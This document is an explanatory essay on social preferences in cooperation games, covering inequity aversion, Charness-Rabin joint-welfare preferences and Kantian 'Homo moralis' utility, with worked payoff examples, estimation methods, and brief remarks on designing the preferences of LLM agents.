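# Social preferences in cooperation: inequity aversion, Kantian morality, and which of them an AI should have

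## Games, payoffs and utility functions

Social preferences are preferences that depend on more than one's own material payoff, which is the money or points one receives. Economists use them to explain why, in laboratory experiments, strangers who meet once and anonymously often cooperate even though each could earn more by letting the other down. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) lists this among the regularities that a theory in which people care only about their own earnings cannot explain. Some of the proposed motives concern how payoffs are distributed, such as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Another, named after Immanuel Kant, is to consider what would happen if everyone acted as you do. Economists call an agent who gives this some weight *Homo moralis*.

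Economists have long asked what motives lead agents to cooperate when they could gain more by defecting. A newer question is which of these motives an artificial agent should have. Companies have begun to let large language models, the programs behind chatbots, set prices, bid in auctions and negotiate deals. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) argues that whoever deploys such an agent should design its preferences beforehand, because agents with different objectives lead to different prices and different outcomes for everyone they deal with. Economists and AI developers can study both questions with the same small set of games.

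### The prisoner's dilemma

In economics, a game is a situation in which what each player receives depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to choose. A belief is the probability a player assigns to each thing the others might do. Utility is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. Economists usually assume that players maximize the utility they expect on average. *Homo economicus* is an agent whose utility is only its own material payoff.

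A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility, given that player's beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment on the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. In the game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The four payoffs are the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff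 S for cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma always has T > R > P > S. The running example has T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 65, 65 | 10, 90 |
| **Defect** | 90, 10 | 25, 25 |

*Homo economicus* defects. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 90 instead of 65; if the other defects, it earns 25 instead of 10. Defection is the best response to any belief whatever, so the agent need not even guess what the other will do. Two such agents end up with 25 each when they could have had 65 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game, and it is also the outcome with the lowest joint welfare, the sum of both players' payoffs: 50 points, against 100 when one player exploits the other and 130 when both cooperate. (Mutual cooperation does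 not always produce the largest sum. It does so only if 2R exceeds T + S, and some of the experimental games below break that condition on purpose.)

The argument assumes that the players care only about the numbers in the table. Experimenters control only the money, and a player who also cares what happens to the other person may rank the four outcomes differently. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma in money but a different game in utility, and cooperation can be a best response.

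When a game is repeated, even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate, because the other player may retaliate in a later round. To remove this incentive, experimenters who study social preferences mostly have people play each game once, with a stranger they will not knowingly meet again.

### Three sequential games and a public good

Most of the evidence in later sections comes from three two-player games in which one player moves before the other. The payoffs are taken from *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023), which reports an experiment with 136 subjects at Tilburg University. Each subject faced six versions of each game, 18 in all, and each point was worth 17 euro cents.

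In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first mover cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees this before choosing. In the mini trust game, the first mover decides whether to invest. If they don't, the game ends and both players receive P. If they do, the second mover either gives back, so that both receive R, or keeps everything, which gives the first mover S and the second mover T. In the mini ultimatum game, the first mover proposes an equal or an unequal split. An equal split takes effect immediately. The second mover can accept an unequal split, which gives the first mover T and the second mover P, or refuse it, which gives both S. The table lists every possible outcome of one version of each game.

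| Game | Course of play | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate, then cooperate | 65 | 65 |
| | Cooperate, then defect | 10 | 90 |
| | Defect, then cooperate | 90 | 10 |
| | Defect, then defect | 25 | 25 |
| Mini trust game | Do not invest | 30 | 30 |
| | Invest, then give back | 60 | 60 |
| | Invest, then keep | 10 | 90 |
| Mini ultimatum game | Equal split | 50 | 50 |
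| | Unequal split, then accept | 80 | 20 |
| | Unequal split, then refuse | 10 | 10 |

A selfish second mover defects in the dilemma, keeps in the trust game, and accepts in the ultimatum game, since 20 points are better than 10. A selfish first mover who expects the second mover to be selfish too anticipates these choices, and so defects, does not invest, and proposes the unequal split.

A selfish first mover's best choice can change with what they expect the second mover to do. In the running example, 31 percent of van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects returned cooperation and 3 percent cooperated even after a defection. Cooperating first therefore earns an average of 0.31 × 65 + 0.69 × 10, or 27.05 points, while defecting first earns 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 25, or 26.95. An entirely selfish first mover who knew these rates would cooperate, because it earns slightly more. But the subjects didn't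 know them. On average they guessed that 25 percent would return cooperation and that 8 percent would cooperate after a defection. Under those beliefs, defecting first earns 30.2 points and cooperating first earns 23.75. So a cooperative first move may come from kindness or from an expectation that cooperating will earn more, and nobody can tell which without asking what the player expected.

One game for larger groups completes the set. In the linear public goods game each of n players starts with an endowment e and contributes some part of it, c, to a common pool. Every point in the pool returns m points to every player, contributors and non-contributors alike. Player i therefore earns

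e − cᵢ + m × (the sum of all contributions), with 1/n < m < 1.

Because m is below 1, each point a player contributes costs that player more than it brings back. Because m is above 1/n, the same point is worth more than one point to the group. Take four players with 20 points each and m = 0.4. If all contribute everything, each earns 32; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and a lone contributor among three free riders earns 8. These four numbers stand in the same order as T, R, P and S, and *Homo economicus* contributes nothing. (Some accounts, including that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, state the game with a multiplier on the whole pool. Dividing that multiplier by n gives m.)

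### How experimenters collect the choices

The sequential games complicate tests of Kantian motives. A Kantian player asks what would happen if the other player used the same strategy, but a second mover can't use a first mover's strategy because the two face different decisions. Van Leeuwen and Alger solved this by randomizing roles. They told subjects that each role was equally likely and that they should choose without knowing which one they would get. Both players then need a plan for both roles, so the game as a whole is symmetric.

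In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, such a plan has three parts: what to do when moving first, after the other player has cooperated, and after the other player has defected. With C for cooperate and D for defect, a conditional cooperator's plan is (C, C, D), and someone who always defects has the plan (D, D, D). There are eight possible plans in this game and four in each of the other two.

The expected payoff of a plan is the average of its expected payoffs in the two roles. Subjects in the running example believed on average that 31 percent of the others would cooperate as first movers. Given this and the beliefs above, the conditional cooperator expects 23.75 points as first mover and 37.4 as second mover, or about 30.6 overall. The constant defector expects 30.2 and 45.15, or about 37.7 overall.

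To see subjects' whole plans, the experimenters used the strategy method, in which each subject states a choice at every decision point, including those that play may never reach. Subjects also guessed what the others would do at each point. At the end, the computer randomly picked one game in which subjects earned points for their decisions and a different one in which they earned points for accurate guesses. Because the two games were different, subjects had little reason to distort their guesses to insure against a bad result.

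These procedures may affect what people do. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite earlier work in which uncertainty about roles made people act less selfishly in dictator games, where one person divides a sum of money. Their own design may therefore overstate social preferences. They also note that studies disagree on whether asking for beliefs raises, lowers or has no effect on contributions to public goods. The wording of a game matters too. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the experimenters called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Van Leeuwen and Alger gave the moves neutral labels such as LEFT and RIGHT, but subjects may still bring their own sense of what kind of situation they are in.

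### From choices to weights

To infer preferences from choices, the researcher first assumes a utility function with unknown weights. The simplest example is altruism, with weight a on the other player's payoff and 1 − a on one's own. Suppose the first mover in the running example has cooperated. If the second mover also cooperates, both players get 65, so the second mover's utility is 65 whatever a is. Defecting gives the second mover a utility of 90 × (1 − a) + 10 × a, which is 90 − 80a. The second mover should therefore cooperate if a is above 25/80, or about 0.31.

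In another of the 18 games, with T = 80, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 20, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/60, or about 0.08. On this model, someone who returns cooperation in this game but not in the running example, where the sacrifice is larger, has a value of a between 0.08 and 0.31. Adding games with other payoffs narrows the range and makes it possible to estimate several weights at once.

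Real subjects are not so tidy. Some return cooperation where it costs a lot and refuse where it costs little, and no single value of a fits them. Researchers therefore assume that people choose better plans more often but not always. In the logit model, which van Leeuwen and Alger use, the probability that a player picks plan x is

p(x) = exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ exp(u(x′)/λ),

where u(x) is the expected utility of the plan and the sum runs over all the plans available. The noise parameter λ sets how loosely choices follow utility. As λ approaches zero the player always takes the best plan; when λ is very large, every plan is about equally likely.

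For a selfish player with the average beliefs above, constant defection is worth 7.1 points more than conditional cooperation. At λ = 7.19, van Leeuwen and Alger's estimate for their subjects taken together, this player would choose constant defection about 2.7 times as often as conditional cooperation. At λ = 2, the player would choose it about 35 times as often.

For any set of weights and any λ, the formula gives the probability of each choice the subjects made, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of all the choices together. A computer then searches for the weights and λ that maximize this likelihood. Researchers can estimate these values for each person separately or for everyone pooled as a single "representative agent".

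Van Leeuwen and Alger tested the method on 500 simulated players whose weights they had chosen. It recovered most of the weights accurately when the noise parameter λ was 0.5 or 5, but much less accurately when it was 20. The median subject in their main sample had a λ of 4.5, so the noise in the real data is mostly tolerable. But the simulated players followed the assumed utility function by construction, and real people may not. For 24 of the 136 subjects, at least one estimate was implausibly large, and the main analysis excludes them. Van Leeuwen and Alger say these subjects may have followed a rule outside the model, or chosen too erratically for any utility function to fit.

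An estimate of this kind summarizes behaviour but does not show the motive behind it. A proposer who offers an equal split in the ultimatum game may dislike being ahead, fear a refusal, or prefer a certain 50 points to a gamble. Stated beliefs help to separate out the fear of refusal, but in a model with no term for risk, a preference for certainty will show up as a dislike of being ahead. The philosopher Lehtinen (2011) goes further in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, arguing that choices cannot define the payoffs of a game at all, and that it is misleading to suppose an experiment could simply discover them.

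Estimated weights need even more careful interpretation for language models, because it is unclear whether anything inside the models corresponds to a weight on someone else's payoff. Lu and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of function to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, call the results "pseudo-true values", meaning the weights that bring the assumed function closest to the observed choices even if the function is wrong. Researchers can still use these weights to compare people and machines on one scale and to predict choices in games that were not used in the estimation. Such predictions test a utility function more fairly than its fit to the choices used to estimate it.

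## Preferences about who gets what

The altruist of the previous section gives the other player's payoff the same weight whether that player is richer or poorer. Most economists who study these games instead use utility functions that let the weight depend on which player has the higher payoff, and sometimes on how the other player has behaved.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the version that economists cite most. For two players, the utility of player i is

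Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ is the player's own material payoff and xⱼ is the other's. The term with α measures behindness aversion: it subtracts α for every point by which the other player earns more. The term with β measures aheadness aversion, and subtracts β for every point by which player i earns more. Only one of the two can apply at a time, and neither does when the payoffs are equal.

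Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At β = 1 they would be willing to throw the dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will pay one dollar to make the other lose 1.25 dollars. Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people enjoy being ahead, which means a negative β, but leave them out because they make almost no difference to the equilibria of the games in the paper.

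With more than two players, each person compares themselves with every other player, and the formula averages the results by dividing both terms by n − 1. It doesn't include inequality among the other players.

The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles by chance. It is less clearly reasonable when one person has worked harder or been luckier than another. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews how merit and luck affect which distributions people prefer.

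In the running example (T = 90, R = 65, P = 25, S = 10), the formula gives a player these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 65 | 10 − 80α |
| **Defect** | 90 − 80β | 25 |

If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover does at least as well by cooperating when 65 ≥ 90 − 80β, that is, when β is at least 25/80, or 0.3125. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − S). If the first mover has defected, cooperating is worth 10 − 80α and defecting is worth 25, so a player whose α is zero or more defects. An inequity-averse player with a high enough β is therefore a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

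When both players move at the same time and both have a β above 0.3125, defection is no longer always the best response. If both have α = β = 0.5, for example, their utilities are 65 for mutual cooperation, −30 for cooperating with a defector, 50 for exploiting a cooperator and 25 for mutual defection. Each player's best response is then to match the other's move. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first.

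Which of them the players reach depends on what they expect. With these weights, cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 55/70, or about 79 percent. Behindness aversion makes this threshold so high. If α were 0 and β still 0.5, it would be 50 percent. So two people who would both be happy to cooperate may defect because neither wants to risk being the only one who cooperates.

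Moving in sequence removes much of this risk. A selfish first mover who knows that the second mover has a high β should cooperate, because the second mover will cooperate in return. Fehr and Schmidt therefore expect more cooperation from first movers in sequential dilemmas than from players in simultaneous ones, and they cite two sets of experiments that found this.

### Altruism in the same dilemma

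An altruist returns cooperation at the same threshold, when a is at least 0.3125. The models differ after a defection. Cooperating then gives the altruist a utility of 10 × (1 − a) + 90 × a, or 10 + 80a, and defecting gives 25. The altruist therefore cooperates if a is at least (P − S)/(T − S), which is 15/80, or 0.1875.

It takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because the second mover gives up less and the first mover gains more. A second mover who returns cooperation gives up 25 points, and the first mover gains 55. A second mover who cooperates with a defector gives up only 15 points, and the defector gains 65. A second mover with a = 0.25 would therefore defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector.

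The choices in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment are evidence against this model. Anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation in the running example should also cooperate after a defection, yet 31 percent of subjects returned cooperation and 3 percent cooperated after a defection. Random error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Altruism may be one of several motives, but it cannot be the main reason these subjects cooperated.

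### Refusing an unfair offer

For the second mover in the mini ultimatum game, accepting the unequal split has a utility of P − α(T − P), and refusing it has a utility of S. An inequity-averse player refuses if

α > (P − S)/(T − P).

For the payoffs in the previous section (80 and 20 if the second mover accepts, 10 each if not), the threshold is 10/60, or about 0.17. An altruist never refuses, because refusing makes both players poorer. The table lists the rules for the two-player games.

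| Second mover's choice | Inequity-averse player (α, β ≥ 0) | Altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation in the dilemma | β ≥ 0.3125 | a ≥ 0.3125 |
| Cooperate with a defector | never | a ≥ 0.1875 |
| Give back in the trust game | β ≥ 0.375 | a ≥ 0.375 |
| Refuse the unequal split | α > 0.17 | never |

In the full ultimatum game the proposer can offer any share of a sum of money, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The second mover refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). Someone with α = 1 insists on at least a third of the money, and no one refuses half, however large their α. This matches the main experimental facts that Fehr and Schmidt list. Proposers almost never offer more than half or less than a fifth, and the lower the offer, the more often people refuse it. These patterns held even when the sum was worth three months' income to the players.

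The model does worse in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. Under the model, a dictator with β below 0.5 keeps everything, and one with β above 0.5 gives exactly half. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt report, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. They reply that the straight-line formula was a simplification. If each further point of advantage bothers a player more than the last, the model can account for intermediate gifts, and its main results for the other games still hold.

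### Free riders and punishment

In the public goods game, suppose that everyone else contributes their whole endowment. A player who holds back one point gains 1 − m points and moves one point ahead of every other player, which costs β in utility. Contributing is therefore a best response only if

β ≥ 1 − m.

In the example with four players and m = 0.4, a player whose β is below 0.6 contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

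One such player can spoil cooperation for the rest. When k members of the group free-ride, a contributor who holds back a point also narrows the gap with those k players. Someone who would otherwise contribute keeps doing so only if

m + β − 1 ≥ (α + β) × k/(n − 1).

A player who minds inequality strongly might have α = β = 0.9. If one of the other three free-rides, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.6, so this player stops contributing too. Fehr and Schmidt prove that with these values of n and m, a single known free rider brings everyone's contributions to zero in equilibrium, however inequity-averse the others are.

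One cannot infer people's preferences directly from their behaviour in a group. In the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. Yet a survey with Fehr as corresponding author concludes that purely self-interested people are a minority. Both can be true if most people are willing to contribute unless others exploit them.

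Competition has a similar effect. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the winning proposer was offering almost all of the money. Inequity aversion doesn't prevent this, because no proposer can bring about an equal outcome alone, and if someone is going to be ahead anyway, each proposer would rather win than lose.

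Behindness aversion undermines cooperation in the plain game, but it supports cooperation when players can pay to punish each other. Suppose it costs a player c points to take one point from someone else. Punishing a free rider narrows the gap with that person, but it also puts the punisher behind the other contributors, who haven't paid. For a lone punisher, punishing is worthwhile if c is below α/((n − 1)(1 + α)). In a group of four, someone with α = 1.5 will pay up to 0.2 points for each point destroyed. If the others know that the group includes such a person, and that this person is also willing to contribute, even selfish players do better by contributing. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter with four players and m = 0.4, about 80 percent of subjects contributed everything in the last round with punishment. Most of the same people contributed close to nothing without it.

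Who gets punished also helps to distinguish inequity aversion from its closest rival. *ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) likewise assumes that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, but it has them compare themselves with the group's average payoff. This makes little difference to which way a player is motivated to act in a two-player game, but it can in a larger group. Suppose three contributors earn 24 points each and a free rider earns 44. The average is 29, so each contributor is 5 points below it. Taking 10 points from either the free rider or a fellow contributor lowers the average by 2.5. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, a player who looks only at the average therefore has no reason to prefer punishing the free rider. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, however, contributors aimed most of their punishment at defectors.

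### Joint welfare, the worst off and reciprocity

When people refuse a low offer or punish a free rider, they reduce inequality and also get back at someone who has treated them badly. The games that made inequity aversion popular rarely separate these motives. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, designed 29 games to pull them apart and ran them with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. They describe a player's utility as

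(1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other's payoff.

The weight w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, w falls by θ in either case. This reduction is a simple form of reciprocity, caring more or less about someone's payoff depending on how they have behaved. Without it, the function is Fehr and Schmidt's with ρ = β and σ = −α. Altruism is the special case ρ = σ = a.

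Charness and Rabin themselves propose that ρ and σ are both positive and that ρ is larger. Such a player cares about joint welfare and gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. The other player's payoff therefore always counts as part of joint welfare, and it counts for more when the other player is behind. Inequity aversion instead requires σ to be negative, so that a player who is behind wants the other to have less.

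The two ideas predict different choices when player B decides between 400 units for each player and an allocation of 750 for player A and 375 for B. An inequity-averse B takes the equal split, since it gives them more money and leaves nobody ahead. About half the participants chose the unequal allocation, giving up 25 units. When B received 400 either way, 69 percent chose to give A 750. None of 36 participants destroyed an allocation of 800 for A and 200 for B when doing so would have left both with nothing.

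Across all the two-player games, B made 35 percent of the sacrifices that only a concern for joint welfare and the worst off could explain, and 8 percent of those that only inequity aversion could explain. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours their model, because the sacrifices needed to reduce inequality were larger on average. But that does not apply when B chose between 400 each and 750 for A with 375 for B. Inequity aversion and self-interest both favoured the equal split, and half the participants still rejected it.

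The other player's conduct also mattered. In some sessions A had first turned down an allocation of 550 each, apparently hoping to get the 750. The share of B players who then gave A the 750 fell from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal". They found little sign that players were more generous to someone who had been kind.

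Their estimates for all participants together put ρ at 0.42 and σ at 0.02, and misbehaviour by the other player lowers either weight by 0.11. In the running example, a player with these weights returns cooperation because 0.42 is above the threshold of 0.3125. A player who cooperated after a defection would end up behind, so the relevant weight is σ, which is far below the required 0.1875 even before subtracting 0.11 for the defection. The model therefore produces conditional cooperation without any dislike of being behind.

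The model explains the ultimatum game poorly. A player would refuse the unequal split in the mini version only if they put a weight below −0.17 on the proposer's payoff, but the lowest estimate is −0.09. Charness and Rabin concede that a model without a motive to punish cannot explain refusals. They also concede that they haven't disproved inequity aversion, because Fehr and Schmidt's model requires only about 40 percent of people to be inequity-averse, which may be compatible with the new data.

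The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel also reported evidence that people care about efficiency, meaning a larger total, and about raising the lowest payoff, which economists call a maximin motive. They then disagreed with Fehr and colleagues about whether economics students behave differently from other people in such experiments. This matters for Charness and Rabin's Barcelona sessions, where most participants studied economics or business. But the Berkeley participants came from a wider range of subjects, and about half of them made the same choice to give up equality at a cost to themselves, so economics training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

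Fehr and Schmidt anticipated the objection about conduct. They treat α and β as shorthand for either a dislike of inequality or a reaction to unfair intentions, since people usually infer the intention from the inequality it causes. They also cite an experiment by Sally Blount in which people demanded more from a human proposer than from a device that made offers at random. Some refused unequal offers even from the device, so resentment can't be the only motive. But if α changes with the reason for an unequal offer, a value measured in one setting may not apply in another.

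### Do the weights carry over from game to game?

Fehr and Schmidt began with ultimatum experiments and asked whether the same weights would account for behaviour elsewhere. They assumed the following mix of people:

| Behindness aversion (α) | Share of people | Aheadness aversion (β) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | | |

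From this they calculated that a random group of four could sustain contributions without punishment less than 3 percent of the time when m = 0.5. The figure rose to 61 percent with punishment in the Fehr and Gächter experiment.

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later accused Fehr and Schmidt of fitting the model selectively, which Fehr and Schmidt denied. The calibration did leave room for choice. An offer of half in the ultimatum game shows that the proposer's β is above 0.5, but not how far above. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, which is the lowest value at which anyone contributes when m = 0.4, so with 0.55 the model would predict no cooperation. The 61 percent figure also depends on the people with β = 0.6 being the same people who have an α of 1 or 4. If α and β were unrelated, it would be under 25 percent.

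In their defence, Fehr and Schmidt called the exercise "rather crude" in the original paper and proposed experiments that could refute the model. Their numbers also fit later data fairly well. In the running example, they predict that 40 percent of second movers will return cooperation and that none will cooperate with a defector. Van Leeuwen and Alger observed 31 and 3 percent.

One proposed test was to measure each person's weights in some games and use them to predict the same person's choices in others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, did this with 72 students, none of them economists. They inferred α from the offers each student refused in an ultimatum game. To infer β, they gave each student a series of choices between taking £20 and leaving the other player nothing, or having both receive some equal amount. A student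 who prefers £14 each to the £20, for example, has a β of at least 0.3.

The students also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of £17, £14, £10 and £7, and a two-player public goods game with m = 0.7. The thresholds for returning cooperation and for contributing are both 0.3, so the model predicted that a student who took the £14 each would also return cooperation, and would contribute if they expected the other player to. The model predicted the group's overall behaviour fairly well but often failed for individuals. A student's inequity aversion in the measuring games only weakly predicted what that student did later.

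Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. Noise may explain part of the failure, since each student played each game only once and a single careless answer could distort a weight. Eleven of the 72 students gave answers from which no exact weight could be calculated. This may not matter to someone predicting how a population will behave, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who treats α and β as stable traits of a person.

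Later estimates support the same conclusion. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. With more weight on the more precise estimates, the average α was 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the average β was 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). Both are clearly positive. The paper found some hints that researchers publish significant results more readily, but after correcting for this, the averages were still positive, at 0.34 and 0.40.

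The estimates differ greatly between kinds of experiment. In games where the other player also makes choices, the mean estimate of α is 0.63. Where one person alone decides who gets what, the mean is 0.12 and the median is slightly below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as evidence that α reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality. The difference also does much to reconcile Fehr and Schmidt with Charness and Rabin, since people seem to mind being behind mainly when someone has put them there. Aversion to being ahead shows the opposite pattern, with a mean of 0.31 when one person decides alone and 0.11 in games between active players.

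The estimates count against two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. They assume that behindness aversion (α) is at least as strong as aheadness aversion (β), but β is at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates. They also assume a link between the two weights, which the 61 percent figure requires, but the weights are practically uncorrelated across those pairs, although many of the pairs are averages for whole groups rather than estimates for single people.

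An average weight also predicts a given person's behavior poorly. If everyone had the average β of 0.33, everyone would return cooperation in the running example, though only just. More than two thirds of the subjects in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment defected instead.

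## Kantian preferences: what if everyone did the same?

The preferences in the previous section all rank outcomes by who ends up with how much. People also justify cooperation by universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone in the same position took it. For example, someone who recycles even when nobody is watching may say that the town would be a dump if everyone stopped. That reason does not depend on how rich the neighbours are or whether they recycle.

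### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned this reasoning into a utility function. They arrived at it by asking which preferences evolution would favour, but one can study the function without accepting that argument. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff a player expects from strategy x when the other player uses strategy y. *Homo moralis* has the utility

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

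The first term is the payoff the player expects. The second, the Kantian term, is the payoff the player would get if the other player used strategy x too. The weight κ, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the player is *Homo economicus*. At κ = 1 the player ignores what the other player will do and picks the strategy that would give the highest payoff if both used it.

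Suppose two players choose at the same time in the running example (T = 90, R = 65, P = 25, S = 10). A player who defects on a cooperator gets 90, but would get 25 if the other defected as well, so that player's utility is 90 × (1 − κ) + 25 × κ, or 90 − 65κ. The other cells are calculated the same way.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 65 | 10 + 55κ |
| **Defect** | 90 − 65κ | 25 |

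A player who expects the other to cooperate should therefore cooperate if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 25/65, or about 0.385. A player who expects the other to defect should cooperate if κ is at least (P − S)/(R − S), which is 15/55, or about 0.273.

The second threshold is lower because the sacrifice is smaller. Switching from defection to cooperation raises the Kantian term from 25 to 65 whatever the other player does, but the player who switches loses 25 real points against a cooperator and only 15 against a defector.

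So a player with κ = 0.3 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. No inequity-averse player does that, but an altruist with a between 0.1875 and 0.3125 does. When two players with κ = 0.3 meet, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, whereas two inequity-averse players with high enough β each want to do the same as the other.

This reversal depends on the payoffs. With T = 80, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 20, exploiting a cooperator gains only 5 points, while cooperating with a defector loses 10. The thresholds are 0.10 against a cooperator and 0.18 against a defector, and a player between the two thresholds is an ordinary conditional cooperator.

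The thresholds also change if players can randomize. Alger and Weibull analyze two players with the same κ who may each cooperate with any probability. In the running example, both defect if κ is at most 0.231, and both cooperate if it is at least 0.455. Between these values, each cooperates with a probability between zero and one, which is one half at κ = 1/3. These thresholds differ from the earlier ones because two players who both randomize will sometimes make different moves, and the Kantian term has to include those cases.

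### Larger groups

With more than two players, "if the others did the same" could mean all of them or only some. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026), a player imagines that each of the others independently switches to the player's own strategy with probability κ. The player's utility is their expected material payoff in that imagined situation. With two players, this gives the formula above.

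In the public goods game, contributing a point costs 1 and brings back m. In the imagined situation, κ(n − 1) of the others, on average, contribute a point as well, and each of their points also brings back m. Contributing is therefore a best response if m × (1 + κ(n − 1)) is at least 1, or

κ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

For m = 0.4 and four players, the threshold is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

This condition does not depend on what the others actually contribute. A player with κ = 0.6 contributes everything even in a group of three free riders, whereas a single known free rider was enough to stop the inequity-averse players of the previous section from contributing. Without some further motive, the model therefore can't explain why people cut their contributions when others exploit them.

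The threshold also depends on group size. If m stays at 0.4 while the group grows to 100, the threshold falls to about 0.015, because a player imagines many more people following their example. If each contributed point always produces 1.6 points for the whole group, m shrinks as the group grows, and the threshold rises to about 0.62 in a group of 100. For an inequity-averse player among full contributors, the threshold is 1 − m for any group size.

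### Plans and roles

In the sequential dilemma, players who don't yet know their role can share a plan that covers both roles, and this changes the prediction. Suppose a selfish player knows how van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects behaved in the running example, including that 29 percent cooperated as first movers. This player would narrowly prefer to cooperate when moving first and would always defect when moving second.

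If this player also returns cooperation, they lose 25 points in the 14.5 percent of cases where they move second and meet a cooperator, or 3.6 points on average. But the payoff of the shared plan rises from 50 (the average of 10 and 90) to 65, so returning cooperation is worthwhile if κ is at least 0.195.

The same player never cooperates with a defector, unless κ is exactly 1, in which case they are indifferent. If everyone followed the plan, nobody would defect first, so the plan's response to a defection doesn't affect the Kantian term. It affects only the real payoff, which is higher if the player defects. So a *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.2, who would defect whatever they expected in the simultaneous game, is a conditional cooperator in the sequential one. This fits the pattern that altruism could not explain, without assuming that players dislike inequality or want to reward kindness.

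A Kantian player can also respond to payoffs that they are sure they won't receive. Van Leeuwen and Alger give the example of a trust game with T = 90, P = 30 and S = 10, in which a player would give back as second mover but is certain that the other player would keep everything. If this player invests, they expect 10 points whether R is 50 or 70, so a player who cares only about the distribution of actual payoffs should make the same decision in both versions. R matters to a Kantian player with no behindness aversion, because it is what both would get if the other gave back too. When R is 50, such a player invests if κ is at least 1/3, and when R is 70, κ only has to be at least 1/5.

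### Universalization and joint welfare

The Kantian term contains only the player's own payoff. But when both players in a symmetric game use the same strategy, each player's expected payoff is half of their joint welfare. The same is true if chance assigns the roles, because a player's expected payoff is then the average of what the two roles earn. A player with κ = 1 therefore chooses the strategy that would produce the largest total payoff if both players used it.

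A player with κ = 1 may not choose the action that makes the actual total as large as possible. Suppose two people each choose A or B. They get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If someone wants the largest actual total and is sure the other will choose B, they choose B too. A player with κ = 1 still chooses A, and both get nothing.

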